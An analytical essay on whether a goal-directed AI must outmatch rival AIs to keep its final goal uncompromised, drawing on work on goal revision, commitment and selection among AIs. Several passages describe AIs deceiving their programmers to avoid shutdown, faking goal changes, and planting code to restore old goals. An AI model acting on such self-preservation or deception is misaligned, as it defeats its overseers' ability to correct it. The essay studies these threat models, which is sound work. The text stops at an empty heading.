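# Does an AI need to outmatch its rivals, or only to be powerful, to keep its goals uncompromised?

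## What do compromise and capability mean here?

Writers on the long-term risks of AI mostly have agents in mind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes these roughly as AI systems that have goals in the world, hold beliefs about it, and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Many expect that a very capable agent would pursue its goal without concessions, because nobody could make it accept less.

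People who hold that expectation usually picture one such agent facing humanity. The case is harder to judge when there are many. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has become so capable that no government, army or company can stop it. There are also a hundred other AIs, each as capable as the first and each with a different goal, such as making staples or computing more digits of pi. Humans cannot make the paperclip AI give anything up, but perhaps the other AIs can. To keep its goal uncompromised, is it enough for the AI to be very powerful, or does it have to be more powerful than everyone who could get in its way?

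The answer depends a good deal on what "goal", "compromise" and "more powerful" mean, and people use each of these terms in several ways.

### Goals, and why an agent would guard them

The paperclip maximiser is a stock example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the version in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), somebody tells a powerful AI to make paperclips, and the AI fools people, amasses resources and eventually turns as much matter as it can into paperclips. Paperclips are its final goal, the thing it values for its own sake. Steel, electricity and its own survival are instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they lead to more paperclips. If aluminium became cheaper than steel, the AI would switch to aluminium without giving up anything it cares about, so even a drastic change of plan is not in itself a compromise.

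The orthogonality thesis is the standard explanation of how a highly intelligent agent could have a pointless goal. Bostrom (2012) set it out in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Because a search for good plans can serve any end, he treats intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. On this view, a superintelligence could aim to count the grains of sand on one beach or to cure disease.

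Bostrom allows that the thesis may have exceptions, since a very simple system might not have room for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in any richer sense, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is all the thesis requires. For the same reason, the thesis could still be true if there were objective moral facts, provided that an agent could plan superbly without grasping them or being moved by them.

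*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes Bostrom's thesis, calling the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns already depends on what it needs. This seems right about organisms, and Bostrom would probably agree, since he expects even an evolved alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring. But his thesis concerns which minds are possible, and how one class of minds arose does not settle that. The criticism has more force against the further idea that the AIs people actually build could have just any goal. The question about rivals can leave that idea open, because it concerns how the presence of other AIs affects one that already has a final goal.

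A refinement by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, matters more here because it separates two meanings of "can go with". The weak reading is that, for more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal, the two are compatible in some environment, while the strong reading is that they are compatible in every environment. One can accept the weak thesis and still think that some environments are hostile to some goals. The environments that interest Miller and colleagues differ mainly in how strong the other agents are.

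An agent will usually keep its final goal because it judges any change by the goal it has now. Miller and colleagues imagine the paperclip AI considering whether to care about thumbtacks instead. It compares the two futures by the number of paperclips in each, $U$. If it keeps its goal, its future self will work to raise $U$, whereas if it switches, its future self will work on thumbtacks and make paperclips only by accident or as a means to something else. The expected value of $U$ is almost always higher if it keeps the goal, so it does.

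The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) had earlier reached much the same conclusion in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Bostrom goes further, suggesting that for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy shuts down, as long as a successor with the same goal keeps running.

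Both allow exceptions. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. Two could arise even for an agent alone in the universe. It might have a final goal about what its own goals should be, or it might find that storing some rarely used part of its goals takes too many resources. The other two depend on other agents, which might be able to read its goals and decide on that basis whether to deal with it, or might have preferences about what its goals are.

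### Four kinds of compromise

Rivals can compromise an AI's goals in at least four ways, and an argument that establishes one of them may not support the others.

In concession, the most familiar kind of compromise, the agent keeps its final goal but lets others have part of the outcome, as when the paperclip maximiser leaves Mars to a staple maximiser in return for peace on Earth. In diversion, the agent also keeps its goal, but it spends resources on competing that it would otherwise have spent on the goal. For example, the maximiser builds missiles out of steel that could have been paperclips. In revision, the agent changes its final goal, as when the maximiser rewrites its own code so that it also values staples for their own sake. In replacement, a goal disappears from a population because other agents displace those that hold it. If paperclip maximisers grow a little more slowly than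 AIs that care only about growth, then after enough rounds of expansion there are no paperclip maximisers left.

Unlike concession, diversion and revision, which happen to an individual agent, replacement happens to a population and can be complete without any agent changing its goal. A group of paperclip maximisers could shrink to nothing while every remaining member still wanted only paperclips. So showing that a clever agent would never alter its own goal does not show that the goal will last.

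Concession and revision are easy to confuse because they can look the same from outside. A reader's comment on the published *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, describes a huge AI that cares about paperclips and a newcomer that cares about staples and has one percent of the bargaining power. They merge into a single mind that cares 99 percent about paperclips and one percent about staples, and both may do better than if they had stayed separate. This is revision, because the merged mind actually values staples. The two could instead have signed a treaty reserving one percent of all matter for staples, and for a long time the world might have looked much the same. But if the staple side lost its power to enforce the deal, an AI that had only conceded would want its one percent back, while the merged mind would still care about staples.

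All of these are losses only relative to a baseline, roughly what the agent could have achieved with the same resources and no one opposing it. A compromise may still be the best option the agent has. An AI that gives up Mars to avoid a ruinous war has conceded something, but it has also acted sensibly by its own standards. "Uncompromised" therefore cannot just mean "doing as well as it can", since a perfectly rational agent in a bad position does that too.

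### Capability, and three comparisons

Absolute capability is what an agent can do, measured without reference to any other agent, such as how much steel it can refine in a day or how hard a proof it can find. Relative capability is how it compares with the agents able to oppose or displace it. An agent's absolute capability can rise while its relative capability stays the same. If all hundred and one AIs in the opening case doubled their capability overnight, each could do far more than before, but none would have gained an advantage over the others.

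Relative capability can mean a ratio or a gap, and the choice sometimes matters. If an AI has 30 units of capability and its rival has 10, the ratio is 3 and the gap is 20. If both capabilities double, the ratio stays at 3 and the gap grows to 40. Whether this improves the AI's position depends on whether the ratio or the gap decides conflicts between them. Such units are a simplification, because a real AI might lead its rivals in persuasion and trail them in manufacturing, and then no single number would describe its position.

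Words like "superhuman" blur the distinction between absolute and relative capability, because they sound absolute but compare an AI with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for instance, use "superintelligent" for machines that can outperform the best human brains in practically every field. That comparison is harmless while humans are the only other party, but it doesn't show how an AI ranks against other AIs.

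Power is different from capability. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, or more exactly by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that its available strategies could produce. In the simplest version of his definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same distributions and some extra ones. Absolute power is then the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so meek that they would go along with whatever toppings anyone proposed. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, though none of them is especially capable. By contrast, the paperclip AI among its hundred peers is immensely capable, but if the others want different things and will not defer, there are many outcomes it cannot bring about because they could block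 them.

So "more powerful" can stand for at least three comparisons:

- The AI is stronger than humans, including their institutions.
- The AI is stronger than any single rival.
- The AI is stronger than all its rivals combined.

Some invented numbers show the difference between outmatching humans, outmatching any single rival, and outmatching everyone combined. Suppose all human institutions together have 1 unit of capability, each of the hundred rival AIs has 10, and, for simplicity, capabilities add up. At 10 units, the paperclip AI is far stronger than humans but only level with each rival. At 50, it is five times as strong as any rival, but humans and rivals together have 1,001 units. It would need to be more than twenty times as capable to outmatch them all at once.

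Millidge describes this as a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and "more powerful than everybody", and he expects coalition politics to take place in that gap. The size of the gap depends on whether the rivals' power simply adds up. Rivals who cannot trust one another may be much less powerful together than the sum of their individual power, while rivals with complementary skills could be more powerful.

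### Singletons

In the extreme case, nobody is left who could offer serious opposition. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls this a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Its domain has to include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies nearby. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once, but only if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

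Bostrom's examples of a singleton include more than the one all-conquering machine that discussions of AI often use the word to mean. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would count. So would a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had come to follow, provided it was prescriptive enough to coordinate action across the whole society. A singleton may contain many different independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal state does. In Bostrom's account, every kind of singleton can solve global coordination problems, among which he includes the evolutionary pathways that could lead a population to a terrible outcome.

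A world can therefore have a singleton while every AI in it still has rivals. If the hundred and one AIs bound themselves to a single enforceable agreement, the agreement could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The paperclip maximiser would be only one of the parties, and might have conceded a great deal. The idea of an AI without rivals is narrower. It matches what Bostrom later called a superintelligent singleton, an agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore set global policy alone. He had this kind of agent in mind when he described an AI that spreads through space and gathers resources without limit. He warned that the reasoning is more complicated for an agent that might have powerful competitors, in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

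### The claim

In these terms, the claim is that an AI can pursue its final goal without concession, diversion, revision or replacement if and only if it is more capable than all the agents that could oppose or displace it put together, regardless of its absolute capability.

This assumes that the AI has a definite final goal and that one agent's capability can be meaningfully compared with a group's. Given those assumptions, the sentence makes two claims, either of which could be false on its own. The "only if" implies that the paperclip AI among its hundred peers must lose something, however capable all of them become. A convincing case of an AI that has peers and gives up nothing would refute this. The "if" implies that an AI with no rivals loses nothing, which would be refuted by a convincing case of an AI that nobody can challenge but whose goal still erodes or goes partly unserved.

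## Why would an agent change its own goals because of rivals?

Rivals give an AI a reason to change its final goal when they can see the goal and will treat the AI differently because of it. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* describes this as an exception to his rule that AIs protect their utility functions. An AI could change its utility function to value revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and then show the new function to a potential attacker. If the attacker believes it, they may not attack. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, credits the idea to Carl Shulman and counts it among a few "odd cases".

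Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström expect that almost any AI too weak to ignore what other agents want would gain by changing its goal. They also expect that very little of the original goal would remain if the AI had enough strong competitors.

### Three environments

Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is by far the strongest agent to keep its utility function, because it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it. They think an AI that faces a few others powerful enough to matter will probably make some changes. If an AI has many comparable competitors, and doing slightly worse than the rest is fatal, they expect it to abandon almost all of its original goal for one suited to survival.

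The January 2020 preprint of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) states without qualification that an AI in an environment crowded with rivals would abandon almost everything. The version published that December weakens the claim by adding "under certain plausible conditions".

The published paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence whose programmers might turn it off. The AI considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it stopped fearing them, and that they would probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want, and later a third each to paperclips, the programmers and humanity. By the time it can overpower everyone, it no longer wants to.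 It spreads through nearby galaxies and eventually meets thousands of peers, and competition with them reduces paperclips to a small percentage of what it cares about.

In this scenario, the AI revises its goal while it is weak and keeps the revision after it becomes strong. An AI without rivals today may therefore have a compromised goal because it had rivals when it was weaker. This is presumably why Miller and colleagues expect an intact goal mainly in an AI that becomes the most powerful agent very quickly.

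An AI with a few strong opponents could also fight them instead of trying to win their trust. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the choice depends on how much the AI expects to get from cooperation compared with conflict. An AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it has less motive to try than an overwhelmingly strong one. If so, moderately strong AIs will often want deals, and having a goal that others trust helps them make those deals.

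Greater intelligence would not remove this pressure and may increase it, because a smarter AI understands game theory better and so will find more revisions to its goals that benefit it. In the story, whenever a member of a coalition gets smarter, its partners conclude that it has become better at betraying them, and it uses much of what it has gained to look trustworthy again. So if all the AIs improve together, the pressure to revise their goals could rise along with their absolute capability. Miller and colleagues use this to argue against the strong orthogonality thesis, because in such an environment the goal an AI ends up with depends partly on how intelligent it is.

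### When does changing a goal pay?

Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an AI to revise its own utility function: it expects the change to bring about more of what it currently values, it cares how other agents will act towards it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. Only the first is needed to make the revision rational, but they think it will usually hold only if the other two do.

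One of the paper's reviewers, in a report that the journal published, asked why an AI would change its goals when it could just change its behaviour. If a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by behaving like an AI that also values staples, it could behave that way and go on valuing only paperclips. Miller and colleagues answered with the example of a villain who can scan an AI's utility function and threatens to destroy everything the AI values unless the AI changes it. Nothing else will satisfy the villain, so the AI's best option is to change its goal. The reviewer accepted the example but doubted that it showed anything general. That seems fair, since most partners in a deal care about an AI's behaviour rather than its values.

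The paper's main example is more ordinary. Alice can play Nice or Mean. The AI wants her to play Nice, so it promises her a reward if she does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI gets 10 paperclips if she plays Nice and none if she plays Mean, and that giving the reward uses up 3. Once Alice has played Nice, the AI has 7 paperclips if it keeps its promise and 10 if it breaks it, so an AI that values only paperclips will break it. Alice expects this and plays Mean, and the AI gets nothing.

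Now suppose the AI visibly adds a penalty to its utility function, equivalent to losing 5 paperclips, for breaking its word. Breaking the promise is now worth 5 to it and keeping the promise is worth 7. Alice can therefore trust the promise and plays Nice, so the AI ends up with 7 paperclips instead of none, which is better even by the standards of its old goal. Threats work in much the same way. Punishing Alice after she has been Mean uses up the AI's resources and gains it nothing, unless it values carrying out its threats.

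*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a similar bargain on a larger scale, in which humanity lets a young AI grow into a superintelligence and the AI agrees in return to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future that humans would like. The page advises against such deals, partly because the AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake. Miller and colleagues would agree about an AI that had kept its original goal, but they add that an AI might make itself value keeping promises to get the deal. This helps only if humans can check that the AI has made the change.

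Reputation might make revision unnecessary when the same agents deal with each other repeatedly, but an agent could still gain more from a single betrayal than it loses in future dealings. An AI that can rewrite itself also has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it could cheat now and give itself a visible dislike of cheating when it next needs to be trusted. Miller and colleagues think that where agents can revise their goals, declining to do so would itself look suspicious. They compare this to a criminal trial before which anyone could cast a spell on themselves that forces them to tell the truth. A defendant who chose not to would seem to have something to hide.

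It is harder to predict what the AI would change its goal to. For example, two agents might have to divide \$100 and get nothing if they cannot agree. An agent that would hate to receive less than \$80 will probably get \$80 from an ordinary opponent, but if both agents have that preference, they both get nothing. Miller and colleagues conclude that we should be very uncertain about which revisions would help in negotiations.

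A commitment to honesty can backfire too. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong stays away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure raids only the surrounding fields. If everyone knows that the AI lies, the attacker learns nothing from its statements and always raids the fields. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true. The attacker can then infer from its silence that the castle is weak, so the AI loses the castle half the time.

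A commenter on *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (Häggström, 2020) suggested that the honest AI could do better by using a public random number generator to decide whether to announce a strong castle. If it kept quiet half the time when the castle was strong, silence would mean a two-thirds chance that the castle was weak. If this left the attacker unsure enough to raid, the attacker would stay away a quarter of the time and never destroy the castle, which is a better result for the AI than lying. Whether becoming honest benefits the AI in this game therefore depends on what else it can commit to.

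### Hyper-competition

All of this could leave an AI with most of its original goal. The paperclip maximiser that deals with Alice still wants paperclips, and has only acquired a dislike of breaking its word. For the stronger prediction, Miller and colleagues define a hyper-competitive environment by four conditions:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that is slightly less competitive than nearby peers dies.
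- Every AI has access to the same technology.
- The AIs do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

Miller and colleagues then imagine that every day each AI meets another at random and plays a game resembling a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. The AIs can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing each other utility functions that favour cooperating with anyone who shows the same. Let $p$ be the fraction of its utility function's weight that an AI gives to influencing others in such ways, with the remaining $1-p$ going to everything else it values, such as paperclips. They assume that an AI with a higher $p$ gets more resources from the game. If many of the AIs are struggling to survive, each has a reason to set its $p$ a little higher than the others do, and $p$ approaches one.

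To be chosen as an ally, an agent needs a higher $p$ than its competitors. If Bill gives 50 percent of his utility function's weight to not betraying friends and Cindy gives 51 percent, then people will choose Cindy, other things being equal. Bill could win them back by raising his to 52 percent.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the process with a classroom example. Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's remaining food, then offers to free 70 percent of the inhabitants from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. The group gains nothing from mutilation, because he will save the same number however much they do it. But each person gains by doing slightly more than the others, so they continue until surviving is hardly better than dying. A binding agreement to limit mutilation would help nearly everyone, just as an agreement to cap $p$ would help the AIs.

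### An illustration with ten AIs

This argument depends on relative capability, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each of ten AIs has resources equal to an endowment plus $10p$. The endowment covers everything that doesn't depend on the AI's goals, such as factories and computing power. In each round the poorest AI dies, with ties broken at random.

Suppose each of the ten AIs has an endowment of 100 and has settled on $p = 0.6$. Each then has 106 units and a 10 percent risk of death. If one AI raises its $p$ to 0.61, it has 106.1 units and no risk, because one of the other nine must now be poorest. Multiplying the weight left for its original goal by its chance of survival gives $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$ before the change and $0.39 \times 1 = 0.39$ after it. At every common value of $p$ below 1, an AI can raise this product by increasing its own $p$ by a small enough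 amount, so none of those values is stable. $p = 1$ is stable because no AI can go higher, and any AI that goes lower becomes the poorest and dies.

An AI that starts with a lead can keep more of its original goal. Suppose the other nine have endowments of 100 and set $p = 1$, so that they have 110 units each. An AI with an endowment of 105 can survive with $p$ just above 0.5, so it keeps almost half of its original weighting. An AI with more than 110 can leave its goal alone. An AI with 85 would have at most 95 and would die whatever it did. If there were one such AI, the nine others could all keep $p$ at zero for that round, because 100 is already enough to beat it. Rivals therefore put pressure on an AI to revise its goal only when they are close enough for a small difference to be fatal.

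Equal AIs still end up at $p = 1$ when each has an endowment of a million, and an AI still escapes the pressure if its endowment exceeds the others' by more than 10. A lead of 10 is 10 percent when the others have 100, but only a thousandth of one percent when they have a million. The absolute gap matters here because revision adds at most 10 units. If revision instead added up to 10 percent of an AI's endowment, an AI would need a lead of more than 10 percent at either scale. In both versions, equal AIs are driven to $p = 1$ however large their endowments are.

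The conclusion that absolute capability does not help depends on the rule that the poorest AI dies, which makes survival a matter of rank. If an AI died only when it had fewer than 105 units, then having a million each would free all ten AIs from any need to revise their goals. Miller and colleagues make survival depend on rank by stipulating that being slightly less competitive than one's peers is fatal.

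In the example, an AI also doesn't have to be stronger than all its rivals put together to keep its goal. An AI with 111 units can do so even though the other nine have 990 units between them. It only has to avoid coming last, because the others have no way to combine against it.

If no new AIs arrive, only one is left after nine rounds. It then has no rivals, but pressure from earlier ones may already have made it give up all of its original goal.

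### Is revision really necessary?

Even if an AI has to win its peers' trust, it might be able to do so without changing its final goal. The reviewer who asked about behaviour suspected that competing AIs would come to act alike without necessarily valuing the same things. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) similarly distinguishes, in formal models, changes to an agent's future policy from changes to its future utility function. If the paperclip maximiser could bind itself to a policy of rewarding Alice whenever she plays Nice, it would concede the reward but still value only paperclips.

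A contract is the obvious way for an AI to make its promises credible. If a third party would enforce the contract, the other side would not need to know what the AI values. Among AIs of similar power, there may be no such enforcer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* compares a world where no AI has a decisive advantage to international relations. Standard theories there hold that states struggle to avoid conflict indefinitely because they cannot reliably commit to peace. On this account, a lack of enforceable commitments leads to continuing losses from arms races and prevents useful trades. Most of these losses are resources diverted from the AIs' goals, so AIs that can't make contracts might lose a lot by having rivals without changing the goals themselves.

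Another of the paper's reviewers proposed a substitute that needs no enforcer. An agent that follows updateless decision theory works out which policy it would have been best to adopt in advance, and follows it even when it would gain by deviating. In the game with Alice, if she can predict what the AI will do, a policy of rewarding her leads to 7 paperclips and a policy of cheating her leads to none. The updateless AI therefore rewards her, purely to get more paperclips. The reviewer thought that agents would probably rather adopt this decision theory than change their utility functions, which could undermine the whole argument. Miller and colleagues left the subject out, and said in the paper that they would not go into the choice of decision theory.

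This seems to me a serious problem for the prediction about revision, but not for the broader idea that rivals can force a compromise. The updateless AI still hands over 3 paperclips that it would have kept if it could simply take what it wanted from Alice. It also needs her to understand how it makes decisions, just as a revised AI needs her to see its utility function.

An AI may struggle to discover another's goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show one another their code, or submit it to a program that reports only their utility functions. An AI that tried to hide its goals would still reveal something about them through its choices unless it deliberately harmed its own interests. An AI spread across light-years would find this deception especially hard to coordinate. However, the code that an AI shows may not be the code it runs. The reviewer who asked about behaviour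 also pointed out that an AI able to edit its utility function once can edit it again, so others may learn little from the function about what the AI will do next. Miller and colleagues reply that others could partly predict these edits, since the AI makes them to influence others.

Pretending to revise its goals would be even better for the AI, because it would gain other agents' trust without having to act on values it does not currently hold. Other agents know this, so they will demand evidence that is hard to fake. Even a genuine change might not last, because the AI could hide a virus near its code that later restores the old goal. The revised AI wouldn't want that, so it would have to spend resources searching for anything its earlier self had planted. Having to provide the evidence and do the search makes revision less attractive to the AI, and the chance that the old goal will return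 makes it less convincing to other agents.

How well pretence works also depends on whom the AI is trying to deceive. In the opening story, the AI decides against deceiving its programmers only because, at its current level of intelligence, they would be too likely to catch it. A far more intelligent AI might easily fool the same programmers, and would then have no reason to revise its goal for their sake. But it might not be able to fool an AI as capable as itself. So if goal revision happens at all, it should be more common among peers than between a superintelligence and humans.

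### Would the goals converge?

The assumption that resources increase with $p$ may not hold all the way up to $p = 1$. An AI that cares a lot about its allies could be easy to exploit, and a utility function that works against one population may fail against another. Miller and colleagues give the example of two utility functions, Aggressive and Passive. An Aggressive AI gets its way against a Passive one, but two Aggressive AIs waste resources fighting each other.

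Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AIs are disputing 10 units. Two Passive AIs get 5 each, an Aggressive one takes all 10 from a Passive one, and two Aggressive ones each lose 5 on average. If a fraction $x$ of the population is Aggressive, an Aggressive AI can expect $10 - 15x$ and a Passive one $5 - 5x$. These are equal when $x$ is one half, so the population settles at half of each, and no single utility function is best for every AI to converge on. But a goal such as making paperclips may still not survive, since AIs of both kinds may have given up their original goals to become Aggressive or Passive.

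The reviewer who raised updateless decision theory also asked why strategic revisions should make goals more alike. Some revisions look quite arbitrary. For example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips and let the enemies find out. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which would serve its original goal. If many agents revised their goals this way, the population's goals might become more varied or keep changing forever. Miller and colleagues replied that convergence is only a possibility.

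If competition did make AIs' goals converge, the AIs might then cooperate to end the competition, as the same reviewer observed. Miller and colleagues agree that this could happen if the shared goal is something like having more paperclips in the universe. However, if each AI wants its own survival, their goals have the same form but still conflict, because only some of them can survive.

The reviewer also suggested that when AIs merge their goals, the total weight they place on each goal may stay roughly constant. If ten AIs average their utility functions, the paperclip maximiser's weight on paperclips falls from 100 percent to 10 percent, but the other nine now each give 10 percent to paperclips too. Miller and colleagues added a section on this "conservation of preferences" and admitted that it goes somewhat against the spirit of their conclusion. This conservation doesn't apply to the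 race over $p$, where the weight taken from paperclips goes to being a better ally or a more dangerous enemy, and no other AI has to take up paperclips in exchange.

### How two voluntary changes can reverse a goal

Even if every revision is an improvement by the goal the AI has at the time, a series of them can turn out terribly by its original goal. Miller and colleagues show this with a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To trust each other, both change their utility functions to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. If each expected the universe to contain 40 units of paperclips and 40 of thumbtacks without the alliance, and now expects 50 of each, both gain by their original goals.

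They then meet a powerful newcomer that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its utility function. Suppose war would leave 20 units of each product, while submission would lead to 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Each ally now values paperclips and thumbtacks equally, so it scores war at 20 and submission at 50, and both submit. The former paperclip maximiser ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips. It would have fought under its original goal, since 20 units of paperclips are better than none.

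An AI that foresaw this could protect itself when it made the first change by adding a clause that makes it hate any further change that would be worse by its original utility function. The former paperclip maximiser would then refuse the newcomer's terms, and a newcomer that knew about the clause might not make the threat. The thumbtack AI would want similar protection, because it has little reason to trust an ally that could stop valuing thumbtacks at the next revision. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might always add such clauses, in which case it would accept only changes that were improvements by every utility function it had ever had.

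They infer that a paperclip maximiser under competition might gradually give less weight to paperclips, but would probably never reduce that weight to zero. An AI might still drop a goal completely for other reasons, such as having fully achieved it or discovered that it made no sense.

But the clause is hard to combine with hyper-competition. If being slightly less competitive is fatal, an AI that keeps one percent of its weight on paperclips will lose to one that keeps none. In the ten-AI example, it would have 109.9 units against the others' 110 and would die in the next round. The clause would have kept the AI caring about paperclips until it died, as intended, but only AIs that had given up their original goals would be left.

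## How does selection remove costly goals from a population?

A goal can disappear from a population because the agents that hold it grow slightly more slowly than agents with another goal. This can happen even if none of them gives up the goal and the competition is less deadly than the contest among the ten AIs.

The spread of farming is a possible historical precedent. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi) points out that farming societies could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, and so tended to win when the two fought over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen to end hunting and gathering. But over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone was a farmer. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in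 which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

### Three requirements

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AIs. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. Goals meet these conditions if AIs have different final goals, their copies and successors mostly inherit those goals, and some goals go with faster growth or better survival than others.

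For selection to favour a goal, the goal must be part of what causes the growth. If paperclip maximisers happened to own the best computers, they might multiply for a while, but this would not be selection for wanting paperclips. Hendrycks includes this requirement in a more exact statement of the conditions for selection, which he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

The conditions can be met without genes or reproduction, because the features of a successful design can spread by imitation. In Hendrycks's example, users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft eventually moved to a new browser that runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

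AIs could meet the inheritance condition unusually well. Assadi notes that they could use digital error correction to preserve complicated values, that they need not die of old age, and that it might be possible to reset their goals if those drifted. This would all help a lineage keep its goal, but if the goal slows the lineage's growth, reliable inheritance also passes that disadvantage to every successor. Omohundro expects almost any self-improving system to guard its goal, so guarding it doesn't protect an AI's lineage from replacement, and can make the replacement more predictable.

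### Growth rates and shares

The replicator equation describes how the mix of goals changes. Let $x_i$ be the share of all resources that agents with goal $i$ control, and let $f_i$ be the rate at which those agents' resources grow. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

where $t$ is time, $dx_i/dt$ is the rate at which the share changes, and $\bar{f}$ is the average growth rate of the whole population. To get the average, we multiply each goal's growth rate $f_j$ by its share $x_j$ and add up the results for every goal $j$. A goal gains share when its holders grow faster than average and loses share when they grow more slowly.

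Suppose that a new technology adds the same amount $c$ to everyone's growth rate. The average also rises by $c$, so the term in brackets becomes $(f_i + c) - (\bar{f} + c)$, which is still $f_i - \bar{f}$. Everyone gets richer sooner, but each goal's share follows the same course as before. The claim that relative capability matters rests on this result. If an AI's capability affects the outcome only through its growth rate, a gain that its rivals match does not affect its share.

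In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a similar idea, the Red Queen hypothesis. A species has to keep adapting just to hold its place, because its competitors, predators and parasites are adapting too. Hendrycks cites Van Valen in observing that arms races in nature, such as those that produced claws, shells and toxins, waste resources and often leave species no better off than their ancestors.

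Even a small difference in growth can have a large effect in the end. Take two lineages of AIs that start with equal resources. One cares only about growth and grows at 10 percent a period. The other spends a twentieth of its growth on making paperclips, so it grows at 9.5 percent. If growth is continuous, the ratio of their resources after $t$ periods is

$$\frac{e^{0.10t}}{e^{0.095t}} = e^{0.005t}$$

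After 1,000 periods the ratio is $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The paperclip lineage's share has fallen from 50% to about 0.67%, although no paperclip maximiser has died or changed its goal.

If both rates were ten times higher, at 100 and 95 percent, the lineages would reach the same ratio after 100 periods. Multiplying both rates therefore speeds up the replacement, while adding the same amount to both doesn't affect the shares. A general improvement in capability acts like multiplication if the goal reduces growth by a fixed proportion, and like addition if it reduces growth by a fixed amount.

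### When does a falling share matter?

The paperclip lineage still grows in absolute terms, and after 1,000 periods at 9.5 percent it has $e^{95}$ times its starting resources. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might be satisfied with this. It has lost something if its goal concerns shares, such as wanting most of the universe's matter to be paperclips, or if resources are finite, so that whatever the other lineage takes is no longer available.

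Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways of losing a competition. The losers may run out of resources and go extinct, or they may survive, perhaps without falling in number, but control an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He considers even the second outcome a disaster if the losers are the agents whose lives are worth living, because the winners use up resources that could have supported more such lives.

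Exponential growth must eventually reach a limit. A lineage that began with one kilogram of matter and grew by 10 percent per period would, after 1,000 periods, need more than 100 billion times the mass of the Sun. Bostrom notes that even if we colonised space in every direction at the speed of light, our resources would grow only polynomially, while an unconstrained population can grow exponentially.

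These limits can also protect the slower lineage. If the growth-only lineage has multiplied its resources by a factor $G$, its lead over the paperclip lineage is $G^{0.05}$. If expansion stops when $G$ is $10^{20}$, the lead is only 10 to 1, and the paperclip lineage holds one eleventh of their combined resources. If its property is secure, it could keep that share forever.

But if the AIs keep losing resources and competing to replace them, selection continues. We can represent this by subtracting the same loss from both growth rates, chosen to keep total resources constant. For the same reason as with $c$, the shares move as before, but because the total is now fixed, the paperclip lineage also shrinks in absolute terms. A slightly costly goal is therefore eventually lost only if resources keep changing hands after growth has stopped.

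### Which goals are costly?

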